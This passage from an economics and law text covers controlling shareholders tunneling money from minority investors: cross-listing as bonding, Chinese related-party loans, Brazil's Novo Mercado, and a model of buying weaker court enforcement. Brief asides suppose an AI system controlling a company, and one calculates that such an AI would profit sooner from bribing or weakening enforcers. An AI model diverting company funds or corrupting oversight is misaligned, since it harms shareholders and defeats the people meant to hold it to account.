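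The directive treats the price of a voluntary bid as fair if the owners of 90% of the shares sought in the bid accept it. A controller with 70% would therefore need to buy 27 of the other 30 percentage points. In effect, the other shareholders judge the price by selling or refusing to sell. All of them can get the same price, unlike the Audi shareholders who sold to Volkswagen. But a controller can still underpay by keeping good news secret.

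Germany also allows squeeze-outs without a bid once a shareholder owns 95%. A court-appointed expert checks the price, and shareholders can ask a judge to raise it. Unlike in Delaware, any increase goes to everyone who was forced out, including those who never went to court.

### Valuing the company

A judge who sets a price has to estimate what the company will earn in the future. If it pays out D a year, growing at a rate g, and investors require a return of r, its value is

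D / (r − g)

Suppose the company with ten million shares pays out 100 million a year and investors require 10%. The value of a share depends heavily on expected growth:

| Expected growth a year | Value of a share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 4% | 167 |
| 6% | 250 |
| 8% | 500 |

Two honest experts who disagree about growth by two percentage points could arrive at prices that differ by half or more. This gap is wider for faster-growing companies, and fast growth is the main reason to own shares in an AI company. The forecasts usually come from the company's own managers, whom the controller can appoint or dismiss.

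The Tesla case had the same weakness. The trial judge said she could not work out from the evidence how much of the plan was fair, and blamed the defendants for not showing it. The Supreme Court replied that the defendants were not responsible for showing it. The courts therefore had to either uphold the whole plan or cancel it, and after seven years of litigation no court had decided what fair pay would have been.

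If directors or shareholders approve the wrong price, or the controller has misled them, only a court can correct the price. To do so, the judge must be able to see the company's real plans and understand its business well enough to value it.

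## Submitting to stricter rules to win investors' trust

In many countries, investors cannot count on courts to have power over a company or to be willing to use it to protect shareholders. A controller in such a country who wants outsiders' money can put the company under a stricter country's rules, a practice economists call *bonding*. Usually the company does this by listing its shares in New York as well as at home, which is called a *cross-listing*.

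### Why a founder would accept stricter rules

Suppose a founder sells 80 of the 100 shares in the company that earns 100 a year. The law at home is weak, so the cost of diversion, k, is 1. In the model of La Porta and colleagues, the founder will then divert 80 a year and leave the outsiders 16. If an American listing raises k to 4, the founder will divert only 20 and the outsiders will get 64. If buyers pay ten times the yearly dividend, and the founder's income is worth the same multiple, the results are:

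| | Rules at home (k = 1) | Rules at home and in New York (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the 80 shares | 160 | 640 |
| Founder's yearly income afterwards | 52 | 28 |
| Value of that income | 520 | 280 |
| Founder's total | 680 | 920 |

The founder gains 240 by bonding, minus the costs of the listing. A controller who sold the shares long ago would gain nothing by bonding and would lose 24 a year. Chicago Policy Review's *No Gains From Good Governance?* suggests that new and growing companies often bond because they do not yet earn enough to give their managers large private benefits.

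The economist René Stulz and the law professor John Coffee both made the case for bonding in 1999, arguing that a company's promise to disclose everything important is more credible if American law can punish it for breaking the promise. *A Free Pass for Foreign Firms?* (Shnitser 2010) quotes Coffee's list of what an American listing adds. The SEC can act against the company, and investors can bring class actions and derivative suits that they could not bring in its home country. The company must publish fuller accounts, more analysts follow it, and large investors can demand protections before they buy new shares. The analysts' scrutiny can help protect investors even if nobody goes to court.

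### The cross-listing premium

*Why are foreign firms listed in the US worth more?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2004) compared foreign companies that had an American listing at the end of 1997 with companies from the same countries that had none. Tobin's q was 16.5% higher for the cross-listed companies. It was 37% higher for those on the major exchanges, even after allowing for other characteristics of the companies and their countries. Foreign companies that trade over the counter or sell shares privately to institutions in the US escape much of the SEC's oversight.

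Shnitser reports that the premium was larger for companies from countries with weak investor protection, as the bonding argument predicts. She also cites estimates that cross-listing lowers the return investors require by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. A company that pays 100 a year forever is worth 1,000 if investors require a 10% return. Its value rises to about 1,053 if they require 9.5%, and to about 1,124 if they require 8.9%.

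But companies choose whether to list in New York, and those with good prospects may be more likely to do so. Some researchers found that the premium disappeared once they accounted for how highly investors had valued each company before it listed. Others followed companies over time and found that the premium lasted, and that listing on London's main market brought no premium. New York therefore seems to have an advantage over London, but it might be a larger pool of buyers, easier trading or publicity rather than stricter law. According to *The Valuation Impact of SEC Enforcement Actions on Nontarget Foreign Firms*, few researchers dispute that companies with American listings are worth more, but critics doubt that enforcement is the reason.

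### How rarely the SEC pursued foreign insiders

American regulators are unusually active overall. From 2000 to 2004 they brought 224 enforcement actions for each trillion dollars of stock market value, against 25 in Britain. Shnitser objects that these totals don't show how regulators treat foreign companies, which also follow looser rules. Foreign companies don't have to file the same quarterly reports as American ones, and they are exempt from several rules on shareholder votes and insiders' trading profits. Since 2007 they have also been able to use international accounting standards without reconciling the figures to American ones. Licht, in *Cross-Listing and Corporate Governance*, argues that the SEC deliberately relaxed the rules that restrain insiders, and that companies cross-list to raise money more cheaply and get more attention, despite the remaining rules.

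Siegel (2005), in *Can foreign firms bond themselves effectively by renting US securities laws?*, found that neither the SEC nor minority shareholders had effectively enforced US securities law against cross-listed companies. By his count, the SEC took legal action against only 13 of them between January 1995 and June 2002. None was from Mexico, South Korea, Brazil or Russia, although insiders in these countries were widely taking company assets at the time. Siegel confirmed wrongdoing at several Mexican companies through newspaper reports and Mexican prosecutions. The SEC also often failed to win the few cases it brought against foreign insiders.

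Siegel's count of 13 is hard to interpret without knowing how many foreign companies the SEC could have pursued. About 890 traded on American exchanges in 2000, and fewer did in earlier years, so the SEC pursued at least 0.2% of them a year. Between 1978 and 2002 it brought accounting cases against about 0.32% of all listed companies a year. The gap between these two rates is smaller than the count of 13 suggests, although Siegel's count covers every kind of case and the 0.32% covers only accounting cases. Shnitser checked SEC records for 2,476 foreign companies registered between 2000 and 2008, and concluded that the SEC was more forgiving towards foreign companies than American ones.

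The law professor Donald Langevoort attributes this to the SEC's limited budget. Investigations abroad cost more, the SEC has to share the credit with foreign regulators, and most of the victims may live elsewhere. A case against an American company protects more American investors and attracts more publicity.

Even a successful case may not deter a controller. In January 2005 the SEC charged the Mexican broadcaster TV Azteca and its chairman, Ricardo Salinas Pliego, with civil fraud. It accused them of hiding his role in self-dealing that earned him $109 million, according to the Washington Post's *SEC Sues Mexican Television Executives* (2005). The title of Zagaris (2005), *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Provisions and SEC-CNVB Cooperation Results in SEC Enforcement Action*, suggests that the SEC needed help from Mexico's own regulator. Salinas Pliego settled for $7.5 million, according to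 Law360's *TV Azteca Owner Settles With SEC for $7.5 Million*. That is about 7% of the alleged gain, so a controller who expected the same penalty would still profit even if he were certain to be caught. TV Azteca withdrew its shares from the New York exchange later that year.

### Reputation without much law

Siegel found that a listing could still help honest companies. Some Mexican insiders exploited the weak enforcement with impunity, but others cross-listed, kept a clean reputation through an economic downturn, and then had privileged access to outside money for years. A downturn tests controllers because they have more reason to take money when returns are low. Siegel concludes that reputation explains the success of cross-listings better than law does. Siegel (2009) examined when a Mexican company could commit itself better through an alliance with a foreign multinational than through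 an American listing.

A 2010 US Supreme Court ruling allowed a more direct test. *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* barred investors who had bought a company's shares on a foreign exchange from joining American class actions for fraud. If the threat of these lawsuits had raised the value of cross-listed shares, their prices should have fallen after the ruling, especially at companies that traded mostly abroad and came from countries with weak law.

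In *What Makes the Bonding Stick?*, Licht, Poliquin and colleagues (2017) found that share prices rose or did not change significantly around the court hearing that revealed the judges' view. The rise was especially clear at companies with more of their value outside the United States, and by some measures it was larger at companies whose home countries had weaker institutions. The quality of disclosure and the frequency of SEC cases stayed about the same afterwards. Investors did not move their trading to New York to keep the right to sue.

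One possible reason is that class actions give shareholders little. The company or its insurer usually pays the settlement, so shareholders partly compensate themselves. About half of the direct costs go to lawyers, and the insiders responsible rarely pay anything. But *Morrison* left the SEC's powers largely in place, and people who bought shares in New York could still sue. The result is evidence against class actions as the source of the premium, but not against every kind of legal enforcement.

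### The lobster trap opens

The law professor Edward Rock compared American securities law to a lobster trap, which is easy to enter and hard to leave. Investors can believe a company's promise to keep disclosing information only if the company cannot withdraw that promise when it has something to hide.

In 2002, the rules became stricter for foreign companies that had already cross-listed in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, banned company loans to executives and required costly checks of accounting controls. Litvak's *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* reports that investors in cross-listed companies reacted badly to news of the law. Companies that already disclosed more and those from better-governed countries lost the most, perhaps because they had the least need for another country's rules.

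From 2002 to 2005, 96 foreign companies ended their registration with the SEC, compared with 22 in the previous 12 years. In 2007 the SEC made deregistering much easier for companies with little American trading. The number of British companies registered with the SEC fell from 143 in 2000 to 44 in 2008. The average premium for a listing on a major exchange fell from 17.5% in 1990 to 2001 to 14.3% in 2002 to 2005. These averages come from a different study and are not comparable with the earlier 37%.

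### Chinese businesses behind offshore contracts

While British companies were leaving, the number of registered companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands rose from 17 to 78. Some of these were holding companies for Chinese businesses. China restricts foreign ownership in industries such as the internet, so a Chinese founder who wants American investors often sets up a company in the Cayman Islands and lists it in New York. The Cayman company owns a Chinese subsidiary, which signs contracts with the business that holds the Chinese licences. The founder and other Chinese citizens remain the legal owners of that business.

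The contracts are meant to reproduce ownership. The business pays its profits to the subsidiary as fees for services. Its legal owners give the subsidiary their voting rights, pledge their shares to it as security, and grant it an option to buy the shares if Chinese law ever allows this. Lawyers call the business a *variable interest entity* (VIE), after the American accounting rule that lets the listed company include the business in its accounts. The accounts look like those of an ordinary group, but investors own shares in a Cayman company that is linked to the business only by contracts. A Chinese court might refuse to enforce those contracts, since they exist to get around a Chinese restriction.

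A dispute at the e-commerce company Alibaba before its New York listing showed the risk. In 2011 Yahoo, then one of its largest shareholders, disclosed that Alibaba had lost ownership of its online payment business, Alipay, to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Alibaba had also ended the contracts that gave it control of Alipay. Ma said that China's licensing rules for payment companies required domestic ownership. Yahoo and the other main investor, SoftBank, negotiated a settlement that promised Alibaba between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay went public or was sold. Both investors had large stakes and people on the board, and Alibaba still wanted to sell shares abroad. Small shareholders would have had much less to bargain with.

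American enforcers can fine the listed company and reach whatever money it keeps outside China. They cannot seize the Chinese business, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a founder who stays there is also out of reach.

### Brazil's Novo Mercado

A country can also offer stricter rules at home and let companies choose them. Brazil had the highest control premiums that Dyck and Zingales found, and its controlling shareholders had little reason to accept a law that would reduce those premiums. In December 2000 the São Paulo stock exchange instead opened the Novo Mercado ("new market"), a listing tier that companies join by contract.

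A company on the Novo Mercado may issue only shares with one vote each. If the controller sells, the buyer must offer the other shareholders the same price per share. Arbitrators settle disputes, so shareholders do not have to wait for Brazil's slow courts. Leaving is expensive because the company has to arrange an offer to buy out its shareholders at a fair price.

Hardly any companies joined the Novo Mercado at first, but more than 100 companies went public in Brazil between 2004 and 2007, most of them there. Foreign investors were putting a lot of money into emerging markets in those years, so the rules were not the only reason. Many older companies kept their non-voting shares and stayed in the tiers with looser rules. This fits the founder's calculation, since a higher price benefits only someone who still has shares to sell.

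The companies that joined could also vote on later changes, and in 2010 they rejected several stricter rules, including one that would have required anyone who reached 30% of the shares to offer to buy the rest. The rules could not guarantee that controlling shareholders would keep their promises. The oil company OGX, controlled by Eike Batista, was listed on the Novo Mercado when it collapsed in 2013. Batista had promised to put up to $1 billion into it, but disputed the obligation when the company asked for the money.

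### Leaving Delaware

American companies can also move from stricter rules to looser ones by reincorporating in another state. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) reports that the two Court of Chancery rulings against Elon Musk's Tesla pay led a number of high-profile companies to leave Delaware, mainly for Nevada and Texas. Tesla's shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2024, and SpaceX had moved there from Delaware earlier that year. Delaware responded with SB 21.

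The case of the travel company Tripadvisor shows how little minority shareholders can do about such a move. Its controller, Greg Maffei, had enough votes to approve a move to Nevada by himself, and most other shareholders did not support it. Shareholders sued, arguing that the move would protect him from future lawsuits. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the lenient business judgment rule, because the move was not meant to avoid any existing or threatened claim and the benefit of avoiding future ones was too speculative.

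Shareholders mostly give up the chance to have a judge review whether a conflicted deal was fair. In Nevada and Texas, a shareholder who wants damages from a director generally has to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

Share prices are a poor guide to the cost of leaving. Investors may already have expected the move, or may expect lower legal bills to offset part of the loss, and companies often announce other news on the same day. Khoo and Tallarita's study of share prices around SB 21 is related evidence, but it concerns a state loosening its own rules, not companies leaving.

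### When the promise holds

In the example, the founder is tempted to leave the stricter rules as soon as the buyers have paid their 640. Going back to the rules at home would then gain the founder 240 and cost the outsiders 480, so the founder has reason to keep the promise only if leaving costs more than 240. A plan to sell ten more shares later would not be enough, since the founder would lose less than 70 on that sale. A company that must raise large sums repeatedly has more to lose, and a rule like the Novo Mercado's compulsory buyout raises the cost of leaving even for a company that needs no more money.

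The enforcer must also be able to take away something the controller values. If it cannot, k stays at 1, and buyers who understand this will pay 160 wherever the shares trade. An AI system running a company would have no money of its own to pay a fine and could not go to prison, so the enforcer would have to act against the company's bank accounts, data centres and human directors. Human shareholders would bear part of any fine on the company.

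A company's promise to follow stricter rules also depends on the enforcer not loosening them. In 1988 the law professor Jeffrey Gordon argued that the New York Stock Exchange's rule of one vote per share was the only secure way for a listed company to promise not to introduce unequal voting rights. According to Licht, the exchanges then failed to put investors' protection ahead of managers' wishes. Delaware and the SEC also loosened their rules when companies left or threatened to leave.

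## Tunneling in Chinese listed companies

A company that bonds itself chooses an enforcer that its controller cannot influence. But most listed Chinese companies are listed only at home, under the rules of a state that is also the country's largest controlling shareholder. Controllers took money so openly in the 1990s and early 2000s that much of the evidence on tunneling through loans comes from China.

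### Companies carved out of larger groups

When China opened its stock exchanges in 1990, it used them mainly to raise money for state companies. A state-owned group would typically put its best factories into a new company, sell a minority of the shares to the public and keep the rest. The group also kept the old debts, the surplus workers and often the workers' schools and hospitals. A listed company with cash therefore often had a parent that badly needed the money. Private groups later built similar structures, often by buying control of a listed company.

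About two-thirds of the shares in these companies did not trade on the exchange, and most of those belonged to the state or to companies it controlled. Owners could sell them only in private deals that needed official approval, usually for a price close to their value in the accounts. If that value was 3 a share and the market price rose from 6 to 12, the public's shares doubled in value while the parent's would still sell for about 3. *Split Share Structure Reform, Corporate Governance, and the Foreign Share Discount Puzzle* points out that state shareholders therefore gained little from a higher share price and had little reason to help private shareholders watch the managers. The hope of selling at a good price can restrain a controller elsewhere, but it hardly applied to state shareholders. A parent that borrowed from its listed company and never repaid also reduced the value of its own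 shares, but it could not sell those shares on the exchange.

### Loans recorded as "other receivables"

*Tunneling through intercorporate loans* (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2009) reports that controllers used such loans to take billions of yuan from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. Jiang and colleagues measured the loans using "other receivables", the balance-sheet account for money owed to a company for reasons other than the sale of goods, which includes loans to its parent. They divided the balance in this account by the company's total assets, so a company with assets of 1,000 and other receivables of 200 has a ratio of 20%.

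This measure works for any company that publishes accounts, even one that does not disclose loans to its controller. But the account also includes harmless items such as deposits and staff advances, so a small balance is weak evidence of tunneling.

A loan of 200 to the parent hardly changes the company's accounts at first, because the company swaps cash for a claim of the same size and both count as assets. According to VoxChina's *Shadow Banking Activities of Non-Financial Firms in China*, loans within a group carried no interest, so the company earns nothing on the 200. If the parent never repays, the company must eventually write off the whole loan, which is four years of profit at 50 a year.

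Companies with large loan balances later had lower profits than other companies and were more likely to get the "special treatment" label that the exchanges put on financially troubled companies. The loans may not have caused all of this, since a parent in trouble may have had a subsidiary in trouble too.

*Corporate governance and tunneling* examined which companies lost the most to their main shareholders. Larger companies lost less, as did those with outsiders on the board, clean audit reports or more dispersed ownership. Companies lost more if they had a lot of debt, belonged to a business group or had also issued shares to foreign investors. The last finding is the opposite of what bonding would predict. Institutional investors such as funds did not prevent tunneling, but had chosen to invest in companies that were already well governed.

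*Related Lending*, which covers 2001 to 2005, found that loans that took money out of companies were more frequent and larger than loans that propped them up.

### State and private controllers

A private controller can keep the money it takes from a listed company. The officials who run a state-owned parent can't legally keep it and have no personal claim to the parent's dividends, but they may still want it to pay the group's workers, rescue another subsidiary or earn a promotion. Private controllers should therefore have a stronger motive to take money permanently, while state groups should have more reason to move it both into and out of their listed companies.

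The evidence fits this only loosely. Cheung, Jing and colleagues (2009) examined deals between listed companies and their controllers in 2001 and 2002. State ownership was above the market average at companies that lost money to their controllers, and higher still at companies that gained. The companies that gained were also larger, so the state may have been protecting its most important companies. These figures cover only two years and don't show that private controllers took less.

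The state can punish the head of a state-owned parent by dismissing them without going to court, but it must fine or prosecute a private controlling owner, or cut off that owner's credit.

The case of Zhao Weiguo, who ran the state-linked technology group Tsinghua Unigroup, shows how the courts treated the two kinds of loss. According to an article by the law firm AnJie Broad (2026), Zhao controlled a listed company without holding any post in it. He had its directors lease a property project to a business run by someone close to him at well below the market price, which cost the company 46 million yuan. For this he got three years in prison and a fine of 2 million yuan. For embezzling a much larger sum of state money, he got a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which courts usually reduce to life in prison.

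### Notices, a share reform and a deadline

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which regulates the stock market, tried to stop the loans with official notices. In 2003 it and the agency that manages state companies banned new loans to controlling shareholders and ordered companies to reduce old balances by at least 30% a year. A parent that owed 100 and repaid at the minimum rate would still owe about 34, interest-free, after three years. Many parents did not obey, and they faced little risk of punishment.

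The share reform, which began in April 2005, aimed to let the controllers' shares trade. Because the newly tradable shares could have lowered the price for everybody else, each controller had to agree on compensation with the owners of tradable shares, two-thirds of whose votes had to approve the plan. Controllers usually gave them about three free shares for every ten they held. In a company with 67 non-tradable and 33 tradable shares, the public would end with about 43 shares and the controller with 57. Minority shareholders could veto something the controller wanted, and they used that power to obtain compensation.

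After the reform, a controller who lowered the share price by taking money from the company would also get less when selling its own shares. *Principal–principal agency problems and stock price crash risk* found that sudden falls in share price became less likely, especially at companies whose controllers had taken a lot before the reform. Many Chinese companies had separate shares for foreign investors, which sold at a discount to the domestic ones. *Split Share Structure Reform* found that this discount shrank, most clearly at companies with more state ownership or more restricted shares. Investors seem to have expected better treatment, but these studies measure prices rather than controllers' behavior, and the evidence that controllers of state companies behaved better is mixed.

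The third remedy threatened individuals with punishment rather than companies. In late 2005 the State Council, China's cabinet, told controllers to repay everything by the end of 2006. In June 2006 betraying a listed company's interests became a crime. That November the CSRC, the police, the central bank and five other agencies announced that managers of parent companies would be punished personally if they missed the deadline.

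The loans then largely disappeared, which VoxChina attributes to the eight agencies' announcement. The timing supports that view, since the ban was already three years old and the agencies added a deadline and a threat to managers' careers. A manager who had borrowed for the good of the group had little reason to lose his job over the money. But the share reform and the new criminal offense came in the same two years, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

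### Channels that replaced the loans

Some controllers use methods that are less visible than loans, such as guarantees, which are not recorded under "other receivables". AnJie Broad describes a case from Wenzhou in which the chairman of a business group had a listed company guarantee more than 1.1 billion yuan for the group without a board vote or disclosure. He also had more than 2.3 billion yuan moved to the group through related parties' accounts. A court found him guilty in July 2024.

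Lending between companies also continued in other forms, including loans to unrelated borrowers. He, Lu and Ongena examined 719 such loans, announced between 2005 and 2012, in *Who gains from credit granted between firms?* On average, the lender's share price fell and the borrower's rose. The lenders' shareholders may have expected to lose their money, or may have thought the lender had run out of good projects of its own.

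China also made companies document their internal controls, such as rules on who must approve a payment. *When Does Internal Control over Financial Reporting Curb Resource Extraction?* found some evidence that these controls reduced tunneling, but many companies never applied them or let managers override them.

*Why Have Some Listed Companies Become "Cash Machines for Their Main Shareholder"?* (2026), on the financial news site CFi, describes three cases from Jiangsu province that show how controllers take money now. In one, the controller of Hanchuan, an automation company, took nearly 40 million yuan through payments to suppliers for purchases with no real business behind them. The purchases had contracts, invoices and approvals, all of which he could arrange as chairman and general manager.

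The parent of the clothing company Hongdou was late in paying its own subsidiary 110 million yuan and fell behind again the next year. The parent and its allies held 61% of Hongdou's shares and had pledged 99% of that holding to lenders. Pledging can make a controller more dangerous to minority shareholders, because a falling share price may lead lenders to demand repayment when the controller's only remaining source of cash is the company.

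In the third case, the Chinese-listed solar company CSI Solar sold three foreign subsidiaries to its controlling shareholder's group. The sale turned 637 million yuan of internal loans into loans to the controller, which repaid them with interest in May 2026. Regulators classed this as diversion too, so official totals include some money that nobody was trying to steal.

### The Kangmei class action

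Kangmei, a privately controlled company that sold traditional Chinese medicine, became the test of whether small investors could recover anything in court. Its founder, Ma Xingtian, had it transfer 11.6 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) to its main shareholder and related parties, which its annual reports did not disclose. The company also overstated its cash, by about 30 billion yuan at the end of 2017. Ma was sentenced to 12 years in prison.

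The investors' case used a procedure from the Securities Law that took effect in 2020. It lets an official investor-protection body authorised by at least 50 investors sue on behalf of everyone affected, except those who opt out. The China Securities Investor Services Center, which the CSRC set up, used it to sue Kangmei. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou awarded 2.46 billion yuan to 52,037 investors, or about 47,000 yuan each. The court held the auditor liable for the full amount alongside the company, and five independent directors liable for 5% or 10% of it, far more than they had earned. Dozens of independent directors at other companies then resigned.

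The award was about a fifth of what the founder had diverted, but it was for a different loss, suffered by people who had bought shares at prices the false accounts had inflated. People who had owned their shares since before the fraud also lost part of the company's money, and this procedure gave them nothing for that loss.

As in American class actions, the company's remaining shareholders bear part of the cost. In December 2025 a court ordered Jintongling, a machinery company that had falsified its accounts for years, to pay 775 million yuan to 43,300 investors, and left the liability of the other defendants for later, according to the CSRC (2026). Jintongling was being reorganised in bankruptcy, and in February 2026 investors received up to 250,000 yuan each in cash, which covered most of them in full.

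Opt-out cases remain rare. The one against Jinzhou Port is only the fifth, while Chinese courts accepted 27,000 securities disputes of all kinds in 2025, 64% more than in 2024, according to Caixin's *China Securities Cases Rise in 2025 as Courts Step Up Market Misconduct* (2026). Investors cannot start an opt-out case unless an official body takes it up, so the state largely decides which frauds lead to compensation on this scale.

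### New duties and new penalties

Under the revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, a controller who holds no post, like Zhao, now owes the company duties of loyalty and diligence if they run its affairs in practice. A controller who instructs directors or executives to harm the company or its shareholders is liable together with them. Unlike Delaware's SB 21, the law sets no minimum share of the votes for these duties. But an AI system has no legal personality in China, so the duties would bind only the people behind it.

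The CSRC has also imposed larger penalties. In 2025 the CSRC pursued 32 cases in which controllers or other insiders had taken more than 100 million yuan from a listed company, according to its figures as summarised by Zan (2026) in the China Securities Journal. The largest penalty Zan reports, 1.7 billion yuan, was for the controllers of two companies in the private Dongxu group and others involved. The CSRC banned 19 people from the securities market and referred the case to the police.

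The CSRC issued 661 penalty decisions in 2025 for all offences, including insider trading and market manipulation, and imposed 15.5 billion yuan in fines and confiscations. In 2024 it issued 592 decisions and imposed 15.3 billion yuan, more than twice the total for 2023, according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator reaffirms zero-tolerance towards illegal market operations* (2025). More penalties do not necessarily mean more diversion, since the CSRC may be catching more of it.

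In April 2026 the CSRC began another campaign to make large shareholders repay diverted money. By October a reporter had counted at least 15 companies that regulators had questioned or punished over such diversions that year, involving about 5.5 billion yuan, according to *Three Regulatory Measures Work Together* (2026), in Securities Times. Twelve had recovered all of their money and one had recovered part. At least seven came under formal investigation even after some or all of the money was returned, because they had already broken the law by hiding the loans.

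The exchanges can now also delist a company if its controller does not repay in time. In August 2026 the Shenzhen exchange warned the drug distributor Neptunus that it could be delisted, after its controlling shareholder had taken 1.26 billion yuan. The threat works because delisting would cost the controller a great deal, but it would also leave minority shareholders with shares that are hard to sell. If the controller has no money left to repay, delisting mainly hurts the minority shareholders it is meant to protect.

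Derivative suits seek to recover the tunneled money. Securities Times reports that the Investor Services Center's suits have helped seven companies recover more than 1.2 billion yuan. The Center does not need the 1% stake that other shareholders must hold for 180 days before they can sue on the company's behalf.

### A state that polices its own companies

Chinese shareholders gained protection mostly when the Communist Party's leaders decided that they should. The CSRC's chairman is also the secretary of its Party committee. At the regulator's annual meeting in January 2026, he presented its plans, including tighter limits on controlling shareholders, as a way of carrying out Party decisions, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026).

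The Chinese state is itself the largest controlling shareholder, but the people who took the money were managers of particular groups, often under local governments, and the leadership in Beijing had reasons to stop them. It wanted the stock market to finance industry, which is difficult if savers expect to lose their money. After 2005 the state could also sell its own shares at the market price, so tunneling by its managers cost it money. The 2006 deadline was credible because the state controlled those managers' careers.

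This protection has been uneven. The leadership has had to run campaigns against the same abuse in 2003, 2006 and 2026, and controllers found new methods in between. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) reports that Chinese share prices now reflect company information about as well as American ones do, but that the market still cannot deter controlling shareholders from organising fraud. Investors may be able to see which companies are likely to lose money to their controllers, and pay less for their shares, but not prevent the losses.

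Nobody can enforce shareholder protection rules against China's leadership. If the government tells a state-controlled bank to lend at low interest rates to struggling property developers, the bank's other shareholders bear part of the cost and have no higher authority to appeal to.

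## When the controller is stronger than the courts

A private controller can also escape the rules if it can bribe, frighten or replace the people who enforce them at courts, regulators and stock exchanges. A controller with enough money can try to do this, but the diversion model of La Porta and colleagues leaves it out by taking the cost of diversion, k, as given.

### Paying for weaker enforcement

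Suppose again that the controller has 20% of the cash-flow rights. It ends up with 28 of every 100 the company earns when k is 4, and with 52 when k is 1. Now suppose it can bring k down from 4 to 1 by spending 100 a year on bribes, campaign donations or jobs for judges' relatives. It gains 24 for every 100 of profit, so the spending pays for itself once the company earns more than about 417 a year. In general, if a company earns E, lowering k from k₀ to k₁ is worth

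E × ((1 − a)² / 2) × (1/k₁ − 1/k₀)

to a controller with a share a of the cash-flow rights, as long as k₁ is at least 1 − a.

| Company's profit | Controller's gain from weaker enforcement | Does the controller pay 100 for it? | Outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | No | 64 |
| 400 | 96 | No | 256 |
| 1,000 | 240 | Yes | 160 |
| 1,600 | 384 | Yes | 256 |

When profit rises from 400 to 1,000, the outsiders' income falls, and it doesn't recover until profit reaches 1,600. A controller with no shares, as an AI system might be, would start paying at a lower profit, about 267, because it gives up no dividends when it diverts money.

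The outsiders lose 48 for every 100 of profit, twice what the controller gains, because diverting more money also wastes more. They could therefore afford to outbid the controller, but thousands of small owners would have to organise to pay for protection they are already legally entitled to.

The result assumes that weakening the courts costs the same whatever the company's profit. If it cost 30 for every 100 of profit, the controller would never pay, however large the company became.

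### What a judge costs

Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer (2003), in *The injustice of inequality*, give a reason why the price might not keep up with profit. In their model, one person takes another's property and the victim sues. Both can secretly bribe the judge. A judge who accepts a bribe gives the briber a hold over them, because a briber who loses anyway can expose the bribe. How much this hurts the judge depends on the briber's political power, since few people listen to an accusation from somebody unimportant. The judge also puts some value on ruling correctly, perhaps from conscience or from fear that a higher court will reverse the decision. The victim wins if

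V > Z_D − Z_P

where V is the value the judge puts on ruling correctly, Z_D is the harm the defendant can do to the judge and Z_P is the harm the victim can do.

Suppose V is 30 and the victim's power is 80. A defendant with a power of 100 loses, because the gap of 20 is smaller than 30. A defendant with a power of 200 wins with a bribe of 110, the judge's 30 plus the victim's 80. The bribe is the same whether the defendant took 1,000 or 100,000. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that taking other people's property becomes more attractive as investments grow. This conclusion depends on how they model bribery, and a judge who could bargain over a share of the proceeds might charge more in bigger cases.

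Lawsuits disappear in a simpler version of the model, where everyone knows in advance how honest the judges are. Nobody harms people who would win in court, and people who would lose don't sue. A country with few shareholder lawsuits may therefore have very good courts or very bad ones.

The model also predicts that people without power stop investing, although the economy may still grow if the powerful take over the projects that others give up. Glaeser and colleagues think the economy loses little when growth depends on a few large projects, as it often does when a country copies foreign industrial technology. Fast growth therefore doesn't show that small owners are safe, and it gives a government less reason to protect them.

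Between 1865 and 1914, American courts were sometimes too weak to restrain the people who controlled companies. In 1868 Cornelius Vanderbilt tried to buy control of the Erie Railroad, and Jay Gould and his allies issued many new shares to stop him. Each side found friendly judges, and the fight ended in massive bribery of judges and New York legislators. The American economy grew during this period, though more slowly than afterwards.

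Glaeser and colleagues also compared 87 countries. Among those with a weak rule of law, countries with a Gini coefficient (a measure of income inequality from 0 to 100) ten points higher grew about 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly. Inequality made no difference to growth where the rule of law was strong. The researchers call this only suggestive, since slow growth may cause inequality, and the test doesn't show that inequality slowed growth by corrupting the courts.

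### Good law in Russia

Russia's mass privatisation between 1992 and 1994 gave nearly 40 million people shares in more than 14,000 companies. The country's 1995 company law appeared to protect minority shareholders. It required large companies to use cumulative voting, and it required large deals with insiders to be approved by shareholders who had no interest in those deals. The American law professors Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman helped draft the law, and they relied on shareholder votes because they expected little from Russian courts.

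Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation in the hope that the profit motive would revive the companies. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), they argue that rapid privatisation probably leads to massive self-dealing unless a country already has good ways to control it. In their view, Russia made this worse by selling control of its largest companies cheaply to dishonest buyers, who used their new wealth to corrupt the government and block reform.

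Yukos is a good example. In Russia's 1995 "loans for shares" scheme, banks lent the government money and took shares in large state companies as security. When the government did not repay, the banks auctioned the shares, often to themselves. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's Bank Menatep got 78% of Yukos this way for a little over $300 million. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman 2010) agrees that the scheme looked corrupt but disputes most other criticisms of it. It argues that Soviet-era managers gained more from privatisation than the new tycoons did, and that the tycoons' companies later did much better than comparable state ones.

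Yukos had just over half of the votes in three oil-producing subsidiaries. At one point it bought the subsidiaries' oil for about $1.30 a barrel, less than a tenth of the world price. Then, in 1999, the subsidiaries proposed to dilute the outside shareholders by selling large numbers of new shares to obscure offshore companies. This needed three-quarters of the votes cast, which Yukos didn't have. The day before the meetings, a judge ruled that the outside shareholders had broken competition law by acting together, and suspended their votes. Armed guards kept many of them out of the meetings, and the proposals passed.

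The law had given minority shareholders a veto, but a court could still decide whose votes counted. Dmitry Vasilyev, the head of Russia's securities commission, investigated but got little help from the rest of the government, and he resigned that October.

### The tax authority as a fellow shareholder

A controller who hides profit from the other shareholders usually hides it from the tax authority too. The state is therefore in a similar position to a minority shareholder, but it also has auditors and police.

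Adding a tax on reported profit at rate t to the diversion model changes the share the controller takes to

s = (1 − a(1 − t)) / k

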